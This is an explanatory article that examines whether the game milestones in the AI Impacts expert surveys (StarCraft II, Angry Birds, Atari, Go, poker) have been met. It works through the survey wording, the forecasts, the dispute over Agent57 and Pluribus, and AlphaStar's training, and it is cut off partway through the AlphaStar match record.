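# Have the game milestones in the AI researcher surveys been met? StarCraft II, Angry Birds and Atari with little practice

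## The survey questions and their exact wording

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine learning researchers estimate when computers will be able to do various things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its broadest question is about the year in which machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also covers narrower tasks called milestones (32 of them in 2016), such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room or writing a bestseller. Seven of the milestones require a machine to play a game: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, Go, poker, an unfamiliar computer game, and two different tests on old Atari games.

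Each milestone has a written description, to which respondents attached dates or probabilities. The shortest horizon in the 2016 form was ten years, which ended in mid-2026, so we can now ask which of the seven milestones have been met. The answer depends heavily on the wording. People who agree about what a program did in a match can still disagree about whether it met the description, because one of them counts a clause that the other considers unimportant.

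### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results question by question. The team wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning. That came to 1,634 people, of whom 352 replied in May and June 2016, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

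The 2022 survey closely repeated the first, drawing 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In October 2023 the organisers expanded to six publication venues and paid respondents $50, and 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes both later surveys. In all three years, each respondent got four randomly chosen tasks, so nobody saw the whole list and most people saw one game question or none.

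The organisers chose these people because they publish on machine learning. They may not know how good a professional StarCraft player is, and Grace and colleagues themselves caution that expertise in AI research does not make someone good at forecasting.

A fourth survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), collected forecasts from 296 NeurIPS and ICML researchers in 2019 and compared them with those of 2016. But it changed or reworded many of the questions, according to the page for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its forecasts can't be reliably compared with those from the three AI Impacts rounds, which used nearly the same wording each time.

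### Seven sentences about games

For every task, respondents were to give the date when it would become feasible, meaning that a top lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the exact wording of the tasks.

**StarCraft II** is a real-time strategy game in which opponents gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that each sees only in part. The machine must "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". The question then lists four features of the game: continuous time, a huge number of possible actions, partly hidden enemies and long-term plans. It doesn't limit how fast the machine may click or specify the maps or the number of matches.

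The list of milestones in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues omits the video clause, which requires the machine to play from a picture. The StarCraft sentence there breaks off after "at least 50" and runs straight into the remarks about the game, probably because typesetting software for scientific papers treats a percent sign as an instruction to ignore the rest of the line. The respondents did see the clause, and it is also in the 2022 and 2023 versions.

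**Angry Birds** is a phone game in which the player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks. The machine must "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". The description adds that this is the goal of a yearly AI contest at IJCAI, a large AI conference, but it doesn't define the milestone as winning that contest.

**All Atari games.** Researchers run games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, on ordinary computers as a standard test. The machine must "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The description names Frostbite as a known difficulty. In that game, the player has to finish several smaller tasks to get the reward for the main one.

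**Half of Atari games after 20 minutes.** The machine has to beat "human novices" at half of the games after "only 20 minutes of training play time", again without knowledge specific to the game.

**Go on a human number of games.** The machine must beat the best players of this board game while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to the form, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life.

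For the unfamiliar game milestone, someone picks at random from computer games, "including difficult ones", and the machine must play the chosen game "about as well as a human novice" with less than ten minutes of practice. The question also includes an important allowance: "The system may train on other games."

**Poker.** The full question is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The World Series is an annual festival of many tournaments with different rules, and the question doesn't name one. Winning is also an odd measure of skill, because luck has a large effect on any single tournament. "Well enough to win" might mean as good as a typical winner, or good enough to have a reasonable chance of winning.

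The descriptions differ in whom the machine has to beat and how much it may practise. In StarCraft, Angry Birds and Go, it has to beat the best living players. In the full set of Atari games, it has to beat professional testers, who are paid to play but hold no titles, and in the two tests of quick learning, it has to beat beginners. Three descriptions limit practice to 20 minutes, ten minutes, or as many games as a Go professional plays in a lifetime, while a StarCraft or Angry Birds program may practise for centuries of game time.

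The unfamiliar-game question explicitly allows the system to learn from other games first, while the 20-minute question does not. The 20-minute question rules out game-specific knowledge, but it is unclear whether that includes general experience with other Atari games.

Because of gaps like these, two judges can reach opposite verdicts. A judge who reads the StarCraft question literally applies only the conditions it states, so a machine with superhuman reflexes could satisfy it, while a machine that received a list of enemy units instead of video could not. A judge who reads for intent asks what the people who wrote and answered the question probably had in mind. That judge might well reverse both decisions, on the grounds that people in 2016 were thinking of cleverness and did not much care what form the input took. Either approach is reasonable, but it is inconsistent to use one for the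 clause about input and the other for the clause about speed.

The organisers mostly left these gaps in place when they revised the questions. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they made small edits between 2016 and 2022 to bring some descriptions up to date. Among the games, the visible change is in the question about all Atari games. The 2016 form said that games like Frostbite "have posed problems" for an early learning program, while the 2022 AI Impacts form says "initially posed problems". The new wording reflected progress in the field, but the condition for meeting the milestone stayed the same.

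### What the researchers forecast

Half the respondents were asked for the number of years until a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half were asked for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years form). The 2017 paper has 25 years instead of 20, but this seems to be a mistake, since the results page and the later surveys all have 20. Both forms measure the same probability curve, so a consistent forecaster would give matching answers.

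The table has the 2016 medians from AI Impacts, with the 50% answers converted to dates. The last two columns, from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, give a forecast that merges the two forms, and the number of people who answered.

| Milestone | Years until 10 / 50 / 90% chance | Date of the 50% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Merged 50% forecast | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
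| StarCraft II from video | 2 / 5 / 10 | 2021 | 70 / 90 / 99% | 6 years (2022) | 24 |
| Angry Birds, new levels | 2 / 4 / 6 | 2020 | 90 / 95 / 99.5% | 3 years (2019) | 39 |
| All Atari games | 5 / 10 / 15 | 2026 | 50 / 60 / 92.5% | 8.8 years (2025) | 38 |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes | 2 / 5 / 10 | 2021 | 40 / 75 / 95% | 6.6 years (2023) | 33 |
| Go, human number of games | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | late 2024 | 10 / 25 / 60% | 17.6 years (2034) | 42 |
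| Unfamiliar game, 10 minutes | 5 / 10 / 15 | 2026 | 25 / 50 / 80% | 12.4 years (2028) | 44 |
| World Series of Poker | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 2019 | 70 / 90 / 99% | 3.6 years (2020) | 37 |

For Atari in 20 minutes, people who answered the first form of the question thought the task 90% likely to be feasible by 2026, while people who answered the second form put it at 40%. The disagreement is worse for Go, which had an even chance by late 2024 in one form and a 10% chance by 2026 in the other. Each form went to a random half of the same experts, so the gap comes largely from how the question was asked, and partly from the small number of respondents.

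Twenty-four people answered the StarCraft question, so if they were split evenly between its two forms, each median is based on about a dozen researchers. Replacing two or three of them with other people could have moved a median by years.

The fixed-years form gave later dates throughout the survey, for both jobs and tasks. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which form is more accurate, so they merged the two. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The merged forecast is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

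In 2016, AI researchers' median answers to the fixed-probabilities question gave all seven game milestones at least an even chance of being met by the middle of 2026. The merged forecast gives five of them at least an even chance by then, all but Go and the unfamiliar game. The fixed-years medians put four at 50% or more within ten years. Adding up all seven of those percentages gives about three and a half milestones, though the sum is only a rough guide because medians don't strictly add up. Judging whether the experts were too optimistic or too cautious about games therefore requires choosing one of these forecasts, except for Angry Birds, which both forms of the question put close to certain by 2026.

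By 2023 each task had around 250 answers, so small samples were no longer a problem. Respondents gave all seven games at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer included proving publishable theorems and wiring a house.

The chart of 2023 forecasts lists 39 tasks from earliest to latest. Angry Birds is 3rd, poker 5th, StarCraft 13th and Atari in 20 minutes 17th. All four come before fine-tuning a language model, which respondents thought at least 50% likely by 2028. All Atari games is 22nd, the unfamiliar game 25th and Go 32nd.

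None of the seven forecasts changed by a statistically significant amount between 2022 and 2023, while forecasts for general human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four new ones gave forecasts four and a half years apart on the question about all Atari games, but within about half a year of each other on the other six games.

The StarCraft milestone could already have been met by 2023, even though thousands of researchers surveyed that year still put it in the future. Grace and colleagues write that the organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved", so a task's presence in the 2023 form doesn't show that they thought it was still unachieved. The form also has no box for "already feasible", so a respondent who believed a task was feasible could only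 write zero years or 100%. The gamma curves start on the day of the survey, so the merged date can be early but never in the past. With answers spread between "done" and "a decade away", the method will always produce a date a few years ahead.

### Agents, frames and the human baseline

Most of the systems that people offer as evidence on these milestones were trained with reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a reward. The program that learns and plays is called an agent. It observes the game, chooses an action, receives some reward (in an Atari game, usually the points it just scored) and adjusts itself to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An episode is one play-through, which ends when the game does or when a time limit is reached.

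The example in the survey form is the deep Q-network, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It is a neural network that takes in the last few screen images and puts out one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The estimate is written Q(s, a), for action a in situation s. After each step the training nudges Q(s, a) towards

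r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that just came in, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less. So the agent learns from its own next guess plus one piece of real information. That works, but slowly, and the form's note on the 20-minute question mentions that the network needed hundreds of hours of play. How well an agent plays for a given amount of experience is its sample efficiency, and the three milestones with a practice limit are tests of it.

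In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or older copies of itself. An opponent of about the right strength is therefore always available, which is how AlphaGo could play a hundred million games.

Papers measure experience in Atari games in either frames or decisions. The console shows 60 frames a second, and agents usually hold each chosen action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions a second. Five minutes of play is therefore 18,000 frames or 4,500 decisions. Papers sometimes call either unit "steps", and confusing the two leads to an error of a factor of four.

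Scores need a common scale as well, because a good result in one Atari game is 20 points and in another it is 20,000. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random play) ÷ (human baseline − random play)

On this scale, pressing buttons at random scores 0 and matching the human baseline scores 1, or 100%. For Frostbite, Mnih and colleagues recorded about 65 points for random play, 4,335 for their human and 328 for the deep Q-network. The network's score is therefore (328 − 65) ÷ (4,335 − 65) = 263 ÷ 4,270, or about 0.06. That is 6% of the way from random play to the human's score, which is why Frostbite ended up in the survey question.

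The human in that formula was a professional games tester. Mnih and colleagues had the tester play the same emulated games as the agent, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. The tester practised each game for about two hours, and the recorded score is the average over roughly 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. Later researchers have mostly kept using human scores of this kind, so a claim that an agent is "superhuman" on Atari often means only that it scored more than this tester did. In a game that a skilled person can keep going for an hour, the five-minute limit holds the score well below what that person could reach. Two hours of practice is also not much for a professional, though it is six times what the machine gets under the 20-minute milestone.

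## What "feasible" means, tried on the question about all Atari games

All seven game milestones are judged by feasibility, meaning whether a top lab could do the task with under a year of work. AI Impacts told respondents to "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." A judge therefore has to infer what a lab could do from evidence that is nearly all about what labs have done.

Any task that somebody has done is feasible, because a lab that has mastered a game once can do it again within a year. But a task can also be feasible when nobody has done it, because labs leave many tasks alone for lack of interest. No company earns anything by mastering an obscure cartridge from 1982, so the fact that none has done so is very weak evidence that none could. Asking whether somebody has done the task is an easier test, but it misses feasible tasks like this one. Asking only whether somebody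 has done it in public also misses anything that a lab keeps to itself.

With games, a lab has usually done something close to the task, but on fewer games or under slightly different rules. Strictly, the task is still undone, but the result is evidence of what the lab could do with another year, and whoever judges the milestone has to decide how strong that evidence is. Someone who counts only exact, published results will mark too few milestones as met, especially among tasks that labs have little reason to attempt.

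Two people have judged the milestone about beating professional testers on all Atari games, and they disagreed. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, concluded in April 2020 that the task was probably feasible. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, marked the milestone as false, almost three years after the program that had convinced Grace became public.

### How Agent57 works and how much it practised

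That program is Agent57, which DeepMind announced on 31 March 2020. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set. Earlier agents had done very well on most of the games but failed on the same few. In the announcement of the same title on DeepMind's website, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) named four games on which all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing.

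In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first point. The deep Q-network explored by occasionally pressing a random button, which almost never gets that far. In Skiing, the player gets a score only at the bottom of the hill, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so an agent has to work out which much earlier moves lost it time.

To help with exploration, Agent57 gets an extra reward for novelty. Whenever the program reaches an unfamiliar situation, it adds an internal reward to the points from the game:

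total reward = game reward + β · novelty reward

The number β sets how much novelty counts. The novelty reward is high when a situation is new within the current episode, and up to five times higher if it is also rare across all of training. Agent57 compares situations by the features that matter for controlling the game, because a program that counted every change in the picture as new could collect rewards by standing still while the scenery moved.

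How much an agent values a delayed point depends on the discount γ. With γ = 0.99, a point loses about two thirds of its value if it arrives 100 decisions later, which is less than seven seconds of play. With γ = 0.9999, the same loss takes 10,000 decisions, or about eleven minutes. An agent needs the higher value for Skiing, but the team found that using it on every game made training very unstable.

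Agent57 learns 32 styles of play at once, ranging from styles that seek novelty and look only seconds ahead to styles that ignore novelty and look minutes ahead. Before each episode a controller picks one of them, usually the one that has scored best lately, so the program finds a suitable style for each game without a person choosing it. Agent57 builds on R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that beat the human baseline on 52 games. Adding the controller to R2D2 raised that to 54, and the complete Agent57 beat the baseline on all 57.

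Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. It trains on each game separately, and 5 billion frames per game were enough to pass the baseline on 51 games. That is more than two and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. It passed the baseline on Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. But the all-Atari milestone has no limit on practice, and the team sped up training by running 256 copies of the game at once, each at about 260 steps a second. Even if a step is a single frame, that gets through 78 billion frames in two weeks.

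### Grace's argument, premise by premise

The day after the announcement, *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) divided the milestone into four questions: whether Agent57 outperformed professional game testers, whether it did so without game-specific knowledge, whether 57 games represent all Atari games, and whether anything else is wrong with the result.

For at least 49 of the games, Grace traced the human baseline to the professional tester in the study by Mnih and colleagues. She was less sure where the other eight scores came from, but guessed that they met a similar standard. She doubted that the testers were very good. They had practised each game for only two hours, and when she searched the web for high scores in a few of the games, she found better ones.

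The scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list support her claim. In this selection, the last column is the human-normalised score, calculated from the other figures.

| Game | Random play | Human baseline | Agent57 (± reported spread) | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 541,281 ± 17,486 | 12,676% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 790 ± 60 | 2,739% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 44,200 ± 8,056 | 387% |
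| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | 23.8 ± 0.1 | 307% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 18,756 ± 9,784 | 284% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 9,352 ± 2,940 | 197% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 ± 29,515 | 115% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 ± 608 | 101% |

The human lost at Tennis on average and scored about 30 in Breakout, where the maximum is 864. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using human world records as the baseline instead, and argued that earlier claims of expert or superhuman play might not be accurate. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the usual baseline may understate what people can do.

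That is a good objection to the word "superhuman", but it barely weakens Grace's premise, because the milestone is about testers. The survey form has a footnote to the paper by Mnih and colleagues, so the people who wrote the question very probably had this baseline in mind. Nobody asked the respondents about record holders, who would be a much harder standard.

Grace thought that Agent57 had no game-specific knowledge "under likely meanings of this somewhat ambiguous term", though she added that she didn't know the technical details well and would like to hear from others. The details support her. The team used the same settings for every game. The program receives a greyscale picture and can choose any of the 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in a given game. Only the style of play that the controller picks varies from game to game, and the controller learns which to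 pick from the scores.

Go-Explore, a program from another research group, also reached human level across the test set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) points out that it depends on a way of shrinking the picture that is "highly specific to Atari". That is knowledge about a console, though, and the survey question only excludes knowledge about a game. A strict judge could still reject Go-Explore on this clause, but would struggle to find a reason to reject Agent57.

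**All Atari games.** This milestone required the most argument from Grace. Agent57 plays 57 games, but there are hundreds for the Atari 2600 and more for Atari's other consoles. She gave two separate reasons to accept the result anyway.

Her first reason was that respondents probably had the 57 games in mind, or at most the games for this one console, because the 57 had been the standard test for years. The survey form contains some support for this that she didn't mention. In the question about 20 minutes of practice, the organisers wrote that the original deep Q-network beat professional testers on "47% of games". That figure only makes sense as a share of the games in the test set. If "all Atari games" means the same games, then Agent57 has met the milestone, and there is no need to argue about what a lab could do.

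Her second reason takes "all" literally and depends on how Marc Bellemare and colleagues chose the games for the test set they created. In July 2012 they took Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari 2600 games. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in their emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 of those at random. Another five had served as a training set, and Grace didn't know where the last two came from. She saw no reason for any of these filters to favour easy games, so she inferred that a program that masters the sample could master the rest without much extra work.

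A random sample does allow this kind of inference. If just one of the 123 games were beyond Agent57, a random draw of 50 would miss it 59% of the time (73 in 123). The draw would miss all such games 35% of the time if there were two, 7% if there were five, and 4% if there were six. So success on all 50 makes it unlikely that more than about five of the 123 are out of reach, but one or two could easily be. Since "all" means every one, the sample alone can't establish it.

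This calculation also favors Agent57 too much, because it treats the 50 games as if they were new to the developers. By 2020, researchers had been designing agents against the same list for about eight years, and DeepMind's team developed Agent57 largely by working on the handful of games where previous agents failed. Grace wrote that a different draw of games might have needed different methods, but her impression was that this wasn't very likely to delay a lab by more than a year.

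The history of the test set gives a rough idea of how much work new games would take. R2D2 beat the human baseline on 52 of the 57 games, and MuZero, another DeepMind program, on 51, so both failed on roughly one game in ten. If Agent57 failed at the same rate on the unfamiliar part of the Wikipedia list, about 30 games would remain. DeepMind's chart of the agents that led to Agent57 dates R2D2 to 2019 and Agent57 to 2020, so the last five games took about a year. But one remedy for exploration and one for delayed reward covered most of the failures, so a new batch of difficult games would more likely need adjustments than new ideas.

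Computing power isn't much of an obstacle either. If each of the 381 games needed as much play as Skiing, at two weeks per game, one training set-up like DeepMind's would take about 14 years, and a lab with 20 of them would finish in nine months. Somebody would also have to connect each game's score to the program, which is routine work. But in games for two players only, the console supplies no opponent, so "outperform" would have to mean winning a match against a tester.

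The amount of play needed has fallen a long way since 2020. Kapturowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, started from Agent57 and built an agent called MEME that beats the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, which is about 75 days of play, compared with 41 years for Agent57. MEME uses each piece of experience to update all 32 of its styles of play, while Agent57 updates only the style that produced it. MEME also propagates new information through its estimates more quickly, with a safeguard against the instability this usually causes. The reduction in play was 721-fold on Skiing and 9-fold on Road Runner, where it was smallest. MEME plays the same 57 games, so it provides no direct evidence about the rest of the catalogue, but a lab working through the catalogue could now try an idea on every game with a small fraction of the play needed in 2020.

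Grace knew of nothing else wrong with the result and suggested waiting a few weeks in case a problem came up.

One is that the tester's episodes lasted at most five minutes, while Agent57's could last 30. Toromanoff and colleagues note that changing the maximum play time can lead to very different results. For most of the games this doesn't matter, because Agent57's score is ten or a hundred times the human's. But on roughly 30% of them its human-normalised score is about six times the human's or less, so in principle the longer episodes could explain the win. Some of these games, like Pong, end on their own when one side reaches 21 points. But in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a tester with half an hour to explore might well have gone further.

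The last victories were also narrow. The score for each game is an average over six training runs, taken at the point in training where that average was highest, which slightly inflates it. In Skiing, Agent57 beat the human by 134 points with a reported spread of 608, and in Private Eye by about 10,000 with a spread of nearly 30,000. If DeepMind had repeated the whole experiment, Agent57 might have beaten the human in 55 or 56 games rather than all 57.

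This would be a serious problem if the question were whether the task had been done, but it matters less for whether the task was feasible. A variant of R2D2 had already scored better than Agent57 at Skiing, and two years after Agent57, MEME passed the baseline on every game, with little variation between runs. The strongest remaining reason for doubt about the testers is the five-minute limit, which a lab could deal with by hiring some testers and giving them half an hour.

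Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, which seems right and perhaps a little cautious. She noted that the median respondent in 2016 had given it only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021, though just 19 people had answered that question. If she was right, the milestone was met about six years before the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance.

### Levermore's count

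In February 2023 Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey had been achieved and compared the result with the experts' median forecasts. He needed a version of "feasible" that he could check, so he asked whether any AI model had passed the milestone and somebody had disclosed it publicly. The survey was then six and a half years old, but a feasible task may take a lab up to a year to carry out, so he subtracted a year and scored the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

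Using this method, he found that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Moving all the forecast dates earlier or later made the score worse, so he judged that the experts had done fairly well.

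Subtracting a year is a sensible way to deal with the definition, but it works only for tasks that a lab wanted to do. If a lab could have mastered every Atari game in 2021 but nobody asked it to, no result would have appeared by 2022 or any later date. Levermore acknowledges that a feasible task may not have been done and that labs may have undisclosed results. He calls his count probably conservative but chose not to correct for this.

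His post has only the word "FALSE" next to the all-Atari milestone, because he kept the reasons for each verdict in a separate appendix. But his method alone is enough to produce that answer. No lab had publicly beaten testers on several hundred games, so a judge who reads "all" literally and looks only for public results will mark the milestone false. Grace also read "all" literally in the second half of her argument, but she reached the opposite conclusion because she asked what a lab could do in a year. So they may not disagree about Agent57.

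The difference matters for his other findings. He marked six of the seven game milestones false, including three that the median respondent had given at least a 50% chance of being met by then. From this and similar results he concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than the experts predicted in games and robotics, and faster in writing and coding. Some of that slowness may be real. But after 2020 the large labs had more reason to work on language than on Atari, and a count of public results can't show whether labs found a task hard or stopped working on it.

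A single verdict also changes the score noticeably. The forecast he recorded for all Atari games was 10%. If that milestone is counted as met, its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average over 32 items rises by 0.025, from 0.21 to about 0.235. A more generous verdict on the machines therefore makes the experts look worse, because it means they were too pessimistic about Atari.

### Poker, which he marked true

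The only game milestone that Levermore counted as met was "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The strongest evidence that it has been met is Pluribus, a program that Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced in July 2019. It plays no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two hidden cards with five shared ones and may bet any amount up to all of their chips.

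Pluribus plays six-player poker, which is much harder for a computer than a two-player game. A two-player game has a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that can't lose in the long run whatever the opponent does, and earlier poker programs approximated it. With three or more players, as Facebook AI explained, there is generally no efficient way to compute one. Pluribus instead developed a "blueprint" strategy by playing against copies of itself, then improved on it during each hand by searching for a better choice in the current situation.

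In one experiment, the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. According to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* (2019), it won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, a very good rate against strong players. The big blind is the compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) describes another experiment, in which Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program and lost. Fortune (2019) lists two winners of the World Series of Poker Main Event, Ferguson and Greg Merson, among the people the program beat.

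Nobody entered Pluribus in the World Series of Poker, and its games differed from the Main Event. Both are no-limit Texas Hold'em, but the Main Event usually has nine players at a table. Players who lose their chips are out, and the compulsory bets keep rising, so for long stretches people play with few chips and have to take risks. Prizes depend on finishing place. In the Pluribus experiments, every player started each hand with the same number of chips, and no one could be eliminated. The Main Event also draws thousands of amateurs, and a good professional makes money by spotting and exploiting their particular mistakes, while Pluribus didn't adapt to individual opponents.

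Levermore seems to have applied different standards to the two games. If the standard is a public result that matches the description, poker should fail along with Atari, since no program had publicly shown that it could play a tournament like this one. If a close result is enough, Agent57's was at least as close as Pluribus's. Agent57 played the games that the field used as its test, against the baseline in the survey's footnote, and lacked only more games of the same kind, while Pluribus would have needed to learn a different format.

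There is a case for treating them differently, and a literal judge could use it to defend both of Levermore's verdicts. If "well enough to win" means only having a reasonable chance of winning, even a moderately strong professional might qualify, and the machine needn't enter or win anything. On that generous reading, a program that beats former champions at six-handed poker easily meets the milestone, despite the change of format. But the Atari milestone requires "all Atari games", so one unbeaten game is enough to leave it unmet.

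But that defence is based only on the wording of the tasks and leaves out the word "feasible", which applies to both. If we ask what a top lab could do in a year, the Atari milestone also counts as met, and the case for poker is stronger than it was under the generous reading. Both were probably feasible by about 2020.

### When a near result is enough

Anyone can claim that a lab could do something if it tried, so "feasible" needs a test. A workable one is to list every difference between what the program did and what the milestone requires, then check whether a lab has already overcome a difference of each kind. If so, and if a lab with plenty of staff and computers could do the work within a year, the near result supports "feasible". If any difference has no such precedent, the result doesn't support it, however impressive the program was. Differences that remain only because nobody cared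 enough to remove them shouldn't count against the machine.

For all Atari games, the list consists of the untested games and the tester's shorter episodes. DeepMind had already extended its agents from 52 games to 57 in about a year, and longer sessions for the testers would cost a few weeks' wages. For poker, the list consists of three more players, rising bets, elimination and weaker opponents. Researchers had recently gone from two players to six, which was the harder step, and a program can practise the new betting rules against copies of itself. Weak opponents are the least certain item, but a program that only plays soundly still profits from their mistakes, though less than it could.

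The same rule gives a different answer if we raise the standard from testers to record holders. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that every algorithm of the time was far from the best possible play in some games. They suggested several possible improvements, but nobody had yet shown that any of them worked. So in 2020, Agent57 was good evidence that a lab could beat testers on every Atari game within a year, but poor evidence that it could beat the world records.

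## StarCraft II: has a machine beaten the best players half the time?

The main evidence on the StarCraft milestone comes from AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind presented in January 2019 and improved during that year. It won ten out of ten games against two professionals, reached the top league of the game's online ranking, and won four out of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. People still disagree about whether it could beat "the best human players" at least half the time, because the two professionals were not the best in the world, and Serral played only five games, under conditions that put him at a disadvantage.

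### The game

A standard match has two players, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Professionals tend to specialise in one race.

Much of the map is hidden, so players have to send scouts to find out what the other side is building. This information is valuable because, as in rock-paper-scissors, every kind of army has another kind that beats it.

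### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar's basic reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, so a program that began with random play would get almost no useful feedback. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to go back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can be worth building, it would have to carry out a long and precise series of steps by chance.

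DeepMind therefore began by training a neural network for each race to imitate human players. The networks learned to predict a player's next action from 971,000 replays of games between players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained them further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. After this training alone, the networks ranked above 84% of human players.

During this stage, the networks also received a summary of the human player's strategy, which listed the first 20 buildings and units and everything that appeared later in the game. In the next stage, DeepMind sometimes used these summaries to reward AlphaStar for following a strategy from a human game. It also penalised the program for departing from the imitator's choices. Both measures kept a wide range of human strategies in use.

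The human games greatly improved the agents' play. In a simplified test with one map and one pairing of races, an agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An agent with all the help from human games reached 1,540. The StarCraft milestone allows this help because it doesn't limit practice or the sources of a program's knowledge.

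In the second stage, AlphaStar learned by playing other versions of itself. DeepMind explained in its October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that ordinary self-play in a game like StarCraft II can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock.

To prevent this, DeepMind set up a league. It trained 12 agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them as extra opponents, almost 900 by the end. The 12 agents had different jobs:

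- **Three main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. These were the agents that later played against people.
- **Three main exploiters** played against the main agents in order to find their weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.
- **Six league exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

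DeepMind reset the exploiters to the imitator from time to time, so that they would find new weaknesses.

A main agent played about half of its games against frozen copies, mostly ones it struggled to beat. If it beat a copy with probability w, the chance of meeting that copy was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where p is positive and a larger p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. With p = 2, a copy that the agent beat half the time would come up 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten, and a copy it always beat would never come up.

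In the simplified test, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540, and adding the two kinds of exploiter raised this to 1,824. The exploiters matter for the milestone because strong human players also win by finding an opponent's weaknesses. But the exploiters could expose only flaws that another version of AlphaStar could find. The whole league trained for 44 days.

### The match record

| Date | Opponent | AlphaStar's race | Result for AlphaStar |
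|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO, a Zerg specialist playing Protoss | Protoss | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa, a Protoss specialist | Protoss | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Protoss | Lost 0–1 |
| Summer 2019 | Anonymous games on the European server | All three | Won 61 of 90 |
| November 2019 | Serral, a Zerg specialist | Protoss (3 games), Terran, Zerg | Won 4–1 |

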